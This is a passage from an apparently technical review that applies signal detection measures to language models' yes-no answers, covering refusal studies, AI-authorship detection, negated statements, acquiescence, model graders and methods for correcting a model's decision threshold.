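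A bigger worry is that the analysis counted only outright refusals as reports. If a model declined to help with something dangerous but offered a safe alternative, the analysis treated that as a miss. The labels came from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which sorted the responses into six kinds without seeing the requests. A human rater agreed with the labels on 72 of 105 responses, but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater considered safe help. Some differences in d' between prompt families may therefore reflect how models decline rather than whether they recognize danger. For example, prompts that encouraged clarifying questions had one of the lower d' values (2.28), perhaps because asking a question about an unsafe request didn't count as refusing it.

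### Telling a model how many texts are AI-written

Refusals are yes-or-no outcomes, so they don't directly show the evidence behind them. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used a task where the evidence is visible. Open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters judged whether a person or an AI had written a German chat message, newspaper segment or textbook summary. Six were *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, and the others were *post-trained* versions of those six, which developers had trained further to act as assistants.

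The model is trying to detect AI authorship, and the evidence is its log-odds of "AI" against "human". Laubrock calculated d' from the AUC of those log-odds and c from the answers they implied.

A sentence added to the prompt stated what share of the texts an AI had written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so c could not move. The average shift over all 72 was 1.19. Reversing the order of the two answer options moved c by 0.78 on average.

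But d' changed too. The stated share moved it by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and answer order moved it by 0.16. The 95% interval for the effect of the stated share excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, compared with about four expected by chance. These changes are small but real, so it is risky to assume that even a plain base-rate hint shifts only the threshold. In the 14 comparisons with the cleanest data, where the answers varied enough under every prompt, c shifted reliably every time and d' only three times.

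Probability theory also tells us how large the shift should be. Raising the prior probability of AI authorship from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal judge would raise its log-odds for every text by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, while five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Part of this excess occurs because post-trained models have more extreme log-odds in general.

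Giving the same information in a different order also changed the size of the shift. In the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the hint gave the human share before the AI share.

### Evidence in the wrong order

Without any hint, most of the models were poor at recognizing AI text, although the texts contained plenty of evidence. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 on the chat messages and was almost perfect on the other two collections. The post-trained Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24. In about three out of four random pairs of one human and one AI text, it rated the human text as more likely to be AI-written.

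Neither a threshold shift nor a preference for the word "human" can produce this result, because both leave the ranking of the texts unchanged. At most, either one would make every answer the same, which gives a d' of zero.

The question contained no negation for the models to miss, so that doesn't explain the result either. Laubrock's analysis points to cues that work for one kind of text and fail for another. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and low readability as signs of AI when they judged the chats. But the AI messages in that collection had a more verbal style and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages, so the cues pointed the wrong way. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal with photographs. The researchers asked models whether two pictures showed the same animal, and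 chose pairs in which different animals looked alike or the same animal looked different. Of 18 models, 17 scored below chance.

The prompt could change discrimination in the authorship task. Placing two labeled examples before each text hardly helped, but sixteen raised d' reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries, presumably by showing the models which features went with which label.

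Post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average, but the effect depended on the prompt. For a given model and collection, moving the question from before the text to after it changed the effect by 0.30 on average. d' fell under all three of Laubrock's prompts in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and collection.

In a separate experiment, Laubrock trained a base model on about 2,000 correctly labeled news texts mixed with ordinary conversations. The model's d' on the newspaper segments was 2.18, compared with −0.06 for a copy trained on the conversations alone. But learning the right cues for news made it worse at judging the chats, where its d' was −0.58, compared with 0.04 for the copy.

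### Statements that contain "not"

Laubrock also had the models judge whether statements were true or false, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Here the negation is in the statement, not the question. To find out whether the models had the information they needed, Laubrock trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe separated true from false negated statements perfectly in all six base models, but the models' answers often separated them much less well.

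| Model | d' of answers, base model | d' of answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The highest value the test can register is 4.54. The figures for the two Gemma base models are less certain because they assigned most of their probability to words other than "true" and "false".

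The Apertus and OLMo 2 base models answered "false" almost every time, with a c of about 3.0 and 2.6 respectively. Moving the threshold would not have helped Apertus, because its log-odds ranked most true statements below false ones. The answers alone would not have revealed this, since both models' answers look like the result of an extreme threshold.

Laubrock trained a probe on statements without negation, and its results suggest why. In both base models, the probe ranked the negated statements in reverse, as if the word "not" were missing. This looks like a polarity error, since the information needed for the right answer was present. Post-training corrected the error in the models that had it.

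Before the first stage of post-training, putting the statement before the question instead of after it lowered d' from 0.80 to −0.14 in the OLMo 2 base model and from −0.88 to −2.13 in Apertus. After that stage, both models scored about the same with either order.

### Do models agree too readily?

People asked whether they agree with a statement tend to agree, regardless of its content. Because of this tendency, called *acquiescence*, survey designers often prefer "Is the weather good or bad?" to "Is the weather good?". One estimate of the size of this effect is about 10%.

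*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models for this bias with questions about legal texts. A neutral question offered two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, every model chose "void" or its equivalent 31% to 203% more often when that meant answering "no" to a question like "Is this clause valid?" than when the question was neutral. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

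The counts for the "disagree" question don't support the paper's conclusion that models lean towards "no" whatever it means. The paper compares the number of "no" answers to this question with the number of times the model chose the *second* label under the neutral wording, but a "no" to "Do you disagree?" means the *first* label. After recoding, the English answers look like this:

| Share choosing the first label | Neutral question | "Is it...?" | "Do you disagree...?" |
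|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 59% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 71% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 43% |

Only GPT-4o has a higher figure in the last column than in the middle one, which is what a preference for "no" would produce. The other four models said "yes" too often across the two wordings, which is closer to human acquiescence than to a lack of it. A consistent model's "yes" shares for the two wordings would add up to 100%, but Llama-3.3-70B said "yes" to 37% of the plain questions and 92% of the "disagree" questions, a total of 129%.

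Some of this effect could come from polarity errors, in which a model treats "disagree" as "agree". Llama-3.1-8B answered "yes" to 59% of each kind of question, as we would expect if it made this error. Polarity errors can't explain the much larger difference between the two shares in Llama-3.3-70B.

All five models chose the first label less often under both yes-no wordings than under the neutral one. They may have needed more evidence for that label when they had to affirm or deny it, or the neutral question may have drawn extra answers to it by always listing it first. The study used only one prompt of each kind, so its data can't show which explanation is right. It isn't safe to assume that models generally lean towards "no". The models tested on FLIPACT also had preferences in both directions.

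### Models as graders

Developers increasingly use models to grade the work of other models. The grader looks for errors, so a hit is a flawed answer that it flags, and a false alarm is a sound answer that it flags. The studies below vary the prompt's instructions for finding errors. They don't run the natural test, which would be to ask the same grader both "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer wrong?"

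Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave a model step-by-step explanations of moral judgments about pictures. Some were sound, and others had a necessary step removed, a contradiction added or a detail invented. In a generic prompt, the researchers asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. In a second prompt, they defined the three types of error and asked which, if any, was present. In a third, they also told the model to check for a missing premise. The d' values in the table come from the published rates.

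| Prompt | False alarms | Missing steps: hits (d') | Contradictions: hits (d') | Invented details: hits (d') |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 20% | 31% (0.3) | 75% (1.5) | 82% (1.8) |
| Defines the error types | 20% | 79% (1.6) | 98% (2.9) | 99% (3.2) |
| Also asks for missing premises | 50% | 90% (1.3) | 82% (0.9) | 80% (0.8) |

Defining the errors improved discrimination, because hits rose sharply and false alarms didn't rise at all. When the prompt then asked specifically for missing premises, the model caught a few more missing steps but raised many more false alarms, mostly because its threshold was lower. But it caught fewer contradictions and invented details than before while raising more false alarms, so it had become worse at detecting them. The same model thus showed both effects found in radiologists. Berbaum's radiologists benefited from a prompt that named the right category,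 and Swensson's did worse when they searched only for nodules.

However, the measured improvement from definitions may be larger than the real one. Park and colleagues kept an altered explanation only if a model judge, using the same three error types, confirmed that it contained the intended error. This selection favors prompts that name those types.

#### A threshold that moved unasked

In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three open models check 929 correct and 929 flawed solutions to math problems. In some runs, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. The request to check the new solution was the same in every run.

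The earlier exchange made the models more lenient. In Ministral-3-14B, false alarms fell from 69% to 63% and hits from 97% to 96%. By the usual formulas, c rose from about −1.2 to −1.0 while d' stayed near 1.4. Across the three models and five wordings of the request, c rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of those increases were significant. None of the changes in d' were significant, but Mazaheri and Mazaheri note that their test for d' was only half as sensitive as the one for c, so they can't exclude a small improvement in d'.

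Adding a sentence to the request about what would happen after the check, for example that the same model would later repair the solution, had a different effect. In the two Qwen models, d' changed significantly in 13 comparisons and fell in all of them, meaning the models became worse at telling sound solutions from flawed ones. This happened even though the added sentence contained no information about the solution or about what counts as an error.

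Some of the other wordings they tried changed false alarms considerably. A plain restatement raised them by 6.8 points in Qwen3.6-35B, and an instruction to be strict raised them by 12.3. An instruction to be lenient cut them by 13.9 points in Ministral but had no clear effect in Qwen3.6-35B. They report only false alarms for these wordings, so we can't tell how much of each change came from the threshold and how much from discrimination. We also can't separate the two in a finding they cite from Jin and Chen, that models reviewing code reject more correct code when also told to give explanations and fixes.

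#### When accuracy hides the change

A model that grades answers, like one that reads X-rays, can shift its threshold with little change in accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.8% across three levels of prompt detail, while a leniency measure fell from 81% to 52%. The figures are consistent with leniency being the share of a grader's errors in which it accepted a wrong answer. If so, the most detailed prompt cut wrongly accepted answers from about 330 to 249 and raised wrongly rejected ones from about 76 to 226, as a stricter threshold would. The graders still accepted wrong answers slightly more often than they rejected right ones, as did the three best graders in *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models.

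In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), adding a wrapper to the prompt improved discrimination when a version of JEV judged whether answers to chemistry questions met each grading criterion. Its rate of wrongly crediting answers fell from 61% to 35%, and it still missed about 10% of the answers that deserved credit. With "criterion met" as the finding, d' rose from about 1.0 to 1.7.

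Negation also affects models that grade text. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compared affirmative and negated versions of the same rule for grading Korean support dialogues. Negation reduced agreement, much more so when the rules were in Korean than in English. In one case the model correctly identified the relevant behavior in the dialogue but applied the negated rule backwards, so its verdict was wrong even though its written explanation was right. Someone who checked only the explanation would have missed the error.

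### How far the pattern extends

Telling a model how readily to report something, or how common it is, usually shifts the model's threshold. This holds for refusals and for judgments of authorship, though Laubrock also measured small changes in discrimination (d'). Discrimination changed substantially when prompts defined the errors to look for, singled out one type of error or supplied labeled examples. It also changed with the grading wrapper, and with prompt order when base models misread negated statements.

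A prompt can affect discrimination without adding useful information, as the sentence about later repairs did. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the wording alone whether a prompt will change discrimination or the decision threshold.

Most of this evidence comes from open models, many of them small, and the frontier models in the refusal study answered too few requests to make up for this. Few of the experiments reverse a question exactly. The legal questions do, but their published counts don't give hit and false-alarm rates for each wording. FLIPACT remains the most informative test on text of a presence question and its opposite.

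## Where in the model is the threshold set, and can it be corrected?

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before it writes the first token of its answer, its last layer holds a list of numbers, the final internal state h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own fixed weights, w, and multiplying h by them gives that token's score. The model then converts all the scores into probabilities. The yes-no margin is the difference between two of the scores:

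m = log P(yes) − log P(no) = (w_yes − w_no) · h

*Seeing without Looking* (2026), a study of vision-language benchmarks, reads the margin from a single pass through the model, before it has generated any text. A model that always picks the likelier of the two words says "yes" when m is above zero and "no" when it is below. The cut is therefore always at zero, and a model is strict or lenient because of where its margins lie relative to zero. (For an absence question, recoding reverses the sign of m.)

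A new wording can add the same constant to every margin, which changes c but not the AUC. It can also reorder the cases, which no constant can undo. In the earlier notation, the margin for a presence question is x − (t + b), so under a single wording the constant combines the evidence threshold with any preference for "no". Removing it corrects for both but doesn't show which one was responsible.

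*Dr. No* (2026) tested the effect of adding a constant, from 0.5 to 10, to vision-language models' score for declining to answer. As the constant grew, the models declined more of the unanswerable questions, eventually nearly all of them, but large constants also made them decline questions they could have answered. Constants between about 1 and 4 gave the best compromise.

### A model that answered "yes" 1,200 times

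Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave small open models a logic test. For each item, the model read some premises and a candidate conclusion, then answered YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, such as an added "not" or a swapped name. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so it scored 50%, with a d' of zero.

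But its margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, equivalent to a d' of about 1.7. Every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, which corresponds to a c of roughly −6. Nobody could have estimated this c from the answers alone, because with 600 items of each kind, the usual correction for rates of 1 gives a c of −3.1 however far the margins are from zero.

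Villuri and colleagues then subtracted one constant from every margin. They fitted it on 29 of the test's 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for all 30. Accuracy rose to 81.0%. The constant was about 2.93, which means the model should say YES only when YES has at least 95% of the two words' combined probability. Centering the margins on their median worked equally well, because half the conclusions were valid.

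Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%. They also reordered individual items somewhat (the rank correlation between margins with and without the examples was 0.79), but this barely improved discrimination, with the AUC rising from 0.88 to 0.89. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, higher than any constant achieved.

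#### Ninety ways to ask

Villuri and colleagues tested whether wording moves the offset by varying the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. In the 90 configurations whose answer words had their ordinary meaning, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (Spearman rank correlation −0.93). Accuracy was at chance when the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero.

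The correlation is partly arithmetic, since a model whose margins are all on one side of zero must score 50% on a balanced test. Differences in skill between the models could also strengthen it. Within each model, however, the AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy, which is better evidence that the wording mostly moved the threshold on this test. Correcting the offset also reduced the standard deviation of Qwen3-4B's accuracy across configurations from 10.7 points to 2.2.

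The constant did not transfer well between wordings. Accuracy was 77–83% when the researchers used it with a wording that had a similar offset, but 63–75% when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Larger models needed less correction. Qwen3-4B's margins were already well placed, so adding a constant to them did not improve its score. The 8-billion-parameter version scored only 84.8% when it answered freely, mainly because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Classifying by its margins with a fitted threshold raised the score to 94.2%.

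These were artificial logic problems in English, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The evidence may also have come partly from how plausible the conclusion sounded. A classifier trained on the 0.6B model's internal states had an AUC of 0.96 with the premises and still had 0.82 without them.

### Three diagnoses

Shifting the margin by a constant can help only if the margin contains the evidence. A probe of the model's internal states, like the ones Laubrock trained, can test whether those states contain evidence that the margin lacks. Villuri and colleagues use the two AUCs to distinguish three reasons for uninformative answers.

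| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A constant |
| Misaligned readout | Near 0.5 | High | A different way of reading the internal state |
| Absent knowledge | Low | Low | Nothing that only rereads the model |

On the logic test, Qwen3-0.6B's main problem was a misplaced threshold. Its readout was also slightly misaligned, with a d' of 1.7 compared with 2.3 for the best probe direction. In Qwen3-4B, both d' values were 3.7.

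The same small model also answered YES to every item in a test about an ant moving across a grid, but for a different reason. On the longer paths, its margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe only 0.58, so there was almost no signal to recover.

Misaligned readouts can be a much bigger problem in other models. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) had five models classify speech recordings from two collections as one of four emotions. The models' answers were right 47% of the time on average, while a probe was right 75% of the time. To break down this gap, Peng and Nuchged also fitted the best linear rule that used only the scores of the four answer options.

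| Model, on the same collection | Its own answers | Best rule on the option scores | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 70% | 90% | 96% |
| Phi-4-MM | 28% | 35% | 72% |

Correcting the output could recover most of Qwen2-Audio's loss but less than half of Phi-4-MM's. Laubrock's base models had a similar readout problem with negated statements. However, a probe's success doesn't mean that the model uses the same information. When Peng and Nuchged replaced the emotional information outside the readout, the answers changed at most two percentage points more often than after a random replacement.

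#### When the ranking is backwards

A margin can also rank cases in reverse, which none of the three diagnoses describes. When Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model could tell the conclusions apart almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. Subtracting a constant left accuracy at about 50%. Reversing the sign of every margin would raise the AUC to 0.97, but an evaluator needs some labeled cases to know that the sign is wrong.

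The 0.6B model scored 38% when Villuri and colleagues negated the question. They report 40 NO answers, 32 of them to invalid conclusions, which fits a balanced sample of 200 items. A NO to the negated question means that the conclusion follows, so the recoded hit rate is 8%, the false-alarm rate is 32%, and d' is about −0.9. Scored as answers to the original question, the same responses give a d' of +0.9. The model seems to have answered as if the question were not negated, with a strong preference for YES. Oddly, its answers showed some ability to tell valid from invalid conclusions only when the question was negated.

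### Where the offset comes from

Some of the offset comes from the answer words themselves. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, had five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters classify short texts using 20 different pairs of label words. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost regardless of the text. Across all the pairs, 45 combinations of model and labels collapsed onto one word, and in 33 of these the model already favored that word before it saw any labeled examples. The examples could also reverse the preference, as with iLLaDA, which favored "safe" without examples but always answered "unsafe" once it had four or more.

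Guo and Yuan also looked for the layer where the preference arises. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output weights to the states of earlier layers. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the difference between the label words' scores stayed near zero until the last few of 32 layers. In LLaDA-Base, it was already large for several word pairs before the first layer. So the models don't all set their thresholds in the same place. The lens can miss a preference that an early layer encodes in a form the output weights don't detect.

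Qwen3-0.6B already had the offset before post-training. Villuri and colleagues found that the base model's margins averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero. Less is known about models that read images. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) says that earlier work on these models' preference for "yes" offered little beyond tentative references to imbalanced training data.

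### A feature that responds to formal wording

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) traced part of the effect of wording to one component inside a medical model. Their benchmark pairs 19,748 questions about chest X-rays with about 92,000 paraphrases written by GPT-4. A model *flips* on a question if any paraphrase changes its yes-or-no answer. Six medical models flipped on 8% to 58% of the questions.

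Replacing a term with a synonym flipped the answer in 6–8% of cases, and changing the framing, for example from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", flipped it in 25–35%. But Sadanandan and Behzadan excluded reversed questions such as "Is X absent?", so these rates don't compare presence questions with absence questions. A revised version of the paper gives rates of 3% to 37% for nine models, but it counts flips per paraphrase instead of per question, so its rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

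One way to look for the cause of a threshold shift is to use a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's internal state down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In MedGemma-4B, feature 3818, in the middle of the network, was among those that changed most in 158 cases where a paraphrase had flipped the answer. It was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is X present?" and nearly inactive for "Can you see X?". The model leaned towards "no" when the feature was active.

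Removing the feature's contribution to the change undid 45% of the shift in the yes-no margin on average and completely reversed 23 of the 158 flips. Formal wording may therefore make the model stricter, much as adding a constant to the margin would. The experiment can't confirm this, because it included only cases that had flipped and didn't measure hits and false alarms separately. The feature might instead move some margins much more than others, which would change their order.

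| MedGemma-4B on American X-rays | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Feature switched off for every question | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Every question rewritten in one standard form | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Switching off the feature changes the model internally, as steering did in the FLIPACT study. Rewriting the questions is simpler, but the model will still have the same offset when it gets the standard wording.

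#### Newer models on the same benchmark

In August 2026, saillab (2026), the University of New Haven laboratory that produced PSF-Med, tested newer models on the 500 hardest questions from each of three collections. Kimi K3 flipped its answer on 5.7% of paraphrases, Claude Opus 5 on 8.4% with thinking mode off and 9.5% with it on, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 9.7%. These rates can't be compared with the earlier ones because the questions were chosen for their difficulty.

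A model can also have a low flip rate because its threshold is extreme. On the Vietnamese X-rays, where the right answer to every question was "yes", GPT-5-mini flipped on only 5.1% of paraphrases, but it said "yes" to only 4.2% of the questions. saillab's main leaderboard excludes a result from a model's average if the model said "yes" to more than 98% of the original questions.

The published accuracy and share of "yes" answers are enough to calculate d' and c for Claude Opus 5 on the Spanish X-rays:

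| | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Hit rate | 34% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 13% |
| d' | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| c | 1.2 | 0.6 |

With thinking on, the model reported a finding much more readily, but its accuracy was identical. Its discrimination may also have fallen, but the d' for the first column is uncertain because that column contains only six false alarms.

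### Subtracting the offset

Most methods for correcting the threshold derive from *contextual calibration*, which Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021. The evaluator asks the model the usual question but replaces the case with "N/A" or an empty string. Because the model then has no evidence to judge, the remaining margin should be the offset, which the evaluator subtracts from the margins of the real cases. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaced "N/A" with random words from the texts being classified, to make the empty case more like the real ones.

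But a model may not treat an empty case as neutral. For Qwen3-0.6B on the logic test, this correction raised accuracy only from 50% to 55.9%, and the estimated offset varied by two standard deviations between placeholders. For X-rays, the empty case would be a blank image, which a model might take for a film without the finding.

*Batch calibration* instead subtracts the average margin of a batch of real cases, which requires no labels. Guo and Yuan point out that all these methods classify a case as "yes" when m is above a reference point k, and differ only in how they choose k. In 45 conditions where a model gave nearly every text the same label, calibrating with content-free inputs restored a reasonable balance in 16, while subtracting the batch average did so in all 45. Batch calibration also restored accuracy in 36 of the 45. In the other nine, the centered margins contained no information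 about the texts, so the models' answers became more balanced but no more accurate.

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) bases its correction on an average over about 100 labeled questions, split equally among the possible right answers. On a set of reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59% without correction. Correcting with content-free inputs added 12 points, batch calibration added 27, and RBCorr added 29. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, correcting with content-free inputs lowered the same model's score by 10 to 14 points, while the other two methods changed it little.

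The corrections were also specific to a prompt format. Bhatt and Ivanova applied one format's correction to another in 624 cases, and only 65 kept at least 80% of the benefit. An evaluator who rewords a question should therefore re-estimate the offset.

### When the finding is rare

Centering margins on their median makes a model report the finding in half of the cases. This works when half of the cases have the finding, as in the logic test. But if only 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the model still reports it in 500 of them, so it raises at least 400 false alarms however well it reads X-rays.

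The table compares three cuts for a model with a d' of 1.5, using the equal-variance formulas and invented figures.

| Where the cut is | c | Pneumonias found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the two distributions | 0 | 77 | 204 | 77% |
| Median of all margins | −0.63 | 92 | 408 | 58% |
| Top tenth of all margins | 0.82 | 47 | 53 | 89% |

If the model's threshold had been at the midpoint to begin with, median centering would have lowered its accuracy by 19 points. Batch calibration uses the average, which is almost as far off, at −0.60. Both the median and the average lie close to the healthy distribution because most patients are healthy. If half the patients had pneumonia, all the thresholds would be in the same place. RBCorr avoids the problem by balancing its labeled set.

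The same difficulty affects any attempt to infer bias from a model's average answer. If a model answers "no" for 90% of X-rays, its threshold may be strict, or 90% of the patients may be healthy. Peng and Nuchged's label-free correction improved accuracy by 1 to 14 points in all ten of their conditions, but they acknowledge that it relied on the four emotions being about equally common.

An evaluator who knows the prevalence can set the threshold so that the share of positive reports matches it, as in the last row of the table. This gives the highest accuracy of the three but misses more than half of the pneumonias, which a hospital might not accept.

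If the prevalence is unknown, unlabeled cases are sometimes enough to estimate it. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, start from a model's average prediction on a development set, which they call its *implicit prior*. For a new set of cases, they adjust each prediction by the ratio of the estimated new class shares to the implicit prior, average the adjusted predictions to get a better estimate of the shares, and repeat.

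This method was tested on JEV, the commercial model from the FLIPACT study, using test sets resampled to change how common each class was. It reduced the gap between JEV's confidence and its accuracy by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, but had no significant effect on three other datasets. Recalibrating with labeled data reduced the gap far more.

The method assumes that only the class shares have changed. If a new wording raised every margin, the method could wrongly estimate a higher prevalence. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) warns more generally that the best correction may be impossible when the true prevalence is unknown.

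### What each correction needs

| Correction | Labeled cases | Access to probabilities | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-free input | None | Yes | Not needed |
| Batch average or median | None | Yes | Must be close to one half |
| Matching reports to prevalence | None | Yes | Must be known |
| Implicit prior | None | Yes | Estimated from the new cases |
| RBCorr | About 100, balanced | Yes | Not needed |
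| Constant fitted for accuracy | Yes | Yes | Should be the same in the labeled cases as in use |
| Worked examples in the prompt | A few | No | Not needed, but the size of the shift is hard to control |
| One standard wording | None | No | Not needed, but the offset remains |

Lack of access to probabilities is often the obstacle to correcting the threshold, because some commercial models return only text. Bhatt and Ivanova suggest estimating the bias of such models by sampling many answers at a high temperature, though this is less precise. It could also take many samples. At the ordinary temperature of 1, Qwen3-0.6B would answer NO only about once in 20 tries for a conclusion right at the cutoff that Villuri and colleagues fitted for it.

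## When do the standard measures mislead?

Most of the comparisons so far use d' and c, and the formulas for both assume that the evidence varies as much among cases with the finding as among cases without it. If it doesn't, moving the threshold also changes d'. An evaluator may then conclude that a model has become worse at telling cases apart when it has only become more likely to report the finding.

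### A moved threshold that looks like lost ability

Suppose the evidence in X-rays without pneumonia has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while in X-rays with pneumonia it has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The wider spread is plausible if some pneumonias are obvious and others barely visible. One wording puts the threshold at 1.5 and another at 0.

| | Threshold at 1.5 | Threshold at 0 |
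|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 84% |
| False-alarm rate | 7% | 50% |
| c | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| d' | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| d_a (explained below) | 1.18 | 1.18 |

The evidence is the same in both columns, but d' falls by a third. If t is the threshold, z(H) is (1.5 − t)/1.5 and z(FA) is −t, so d' = 1 + t/3, which rises as the threshold gets stricter. If the standard deviations were equal, t would cancel out.

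If we plot z(H) against z(FA) for every possible threshold, we get a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation without the finding divided by the standard deviation with it, here 1/1.5 or about 0.67. The measure d_a uses this slope to correct for the unequal spread:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(FA))

In the example, the last bracket equals 1 at both thresholds, so d_a is about 1.18 at each. When s is 1, d_a equals d'. The AUC is Φ(d_a/√2), which is about 0.80 here.

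The distortion matters most when the evidence is weak. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* (Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau, 2026) gives an example with the same standard deviations but a mean of only 0.5 for cases with the signal. In this example, d_a is 0.39, but a threshold of −1 gives a d' of exactly zero, as if the observer were guessing.

### How unequal the spread is in practice

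Miyoshi and colleagues reanalyzed 11 datasets in which people tried to detect faint patterns or letters. The standard deviation was on average about 1.5 times as large when the target was present as when it was absent, and d' was 29% higher than d_a. The gap between d' and d_a was larger for people with stricter thresholds, as the formula predicts.

A study of airport security officers more closely resembles rewording a question about an X-ray. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), 31 officers inspected some bags as they would at work. For other bags, they were told to call a bag harmless only if they recognized every object in it as harmless. Ten officers hardly changed how often they rejected bags, so the analysis excluded them. Among the other 21, the second instruction raised hits on familiar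 weapons from 79% to 90% and false alarms from 9% to 25%.

By the usual formula, the second instruction made these officers worse at detecting weapons, with d' falling from 2.25 to 2.01 for familiar weapons and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar ones. But d_a, calculated with a slope of 0.6 from earlier research, did not change significantly for either. The officers' eyes landed on the weapons about as often under both instructions, so their search probably hadn't changed. In a second experiment, the average slope calculated from 122 officers' confidence ratings was 0.54.

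Slopes this low could explain some of the drops in d' described earlier. An evaluator can calculate the slope that would put two operating points on the same curve by dividing the change in z(H) by the change in z(FA).

| Change | d' before and after | Slope needed for a pure threshold shift |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' grader, when also told to look for missing premises (missing steps) | 1.6, 1.3 | about 0.55 |
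| Claude Opus 5 on Spanish X-rays, when thinking was turned on | 1.6, 1.1 | about 0.45 |
| Swensson's radiologists, when told to look for nodules | 2.05, 1.55 | about 0.35 |

A slope like the security officers' would explain the grader's result without any loss of ability. Explaining Claude's result the same way would take a slightly lower slope, which is hard to rule out because one condition had only six false alarms. The radiologists' slope would have to be lower still, so they probably did get somewhat worse. No slope can explain the grader's worse results on contradictions and invented details.

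#### Estimating the slope

An evaluator cannot measure the slope from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. If d' falls whenever c falls across several wordings, the standard measures may be misleading. Measuring the slope requires graded evidence, either the yes-no margin or confidence ratings.

In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of memory experiments in which two conditions differed in threshold but not in discrimination. A sound measure should show a significant difference in discrimination in only about 5% of them. With a slope of 0.8, d′ showed a significant difference in up to 100%, and its error rate rose in larger experiments because they measured the wrong quantity more precisely. Percent correct did no better. The error rate of d_a stayed near 5% in most simulations with bell-shaped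 distributions, but not with rectangular ones.

The AUC from a six-point rating scale was also misleading when the threshold moved far enough. The usual calculation joins the points on the ROC curve with straight lines, which reduces the measured area by an amount that depends on where the points lie. This matters little for the yes-no margin, because nearly every case has its own value, so the curve has hundreds of points.

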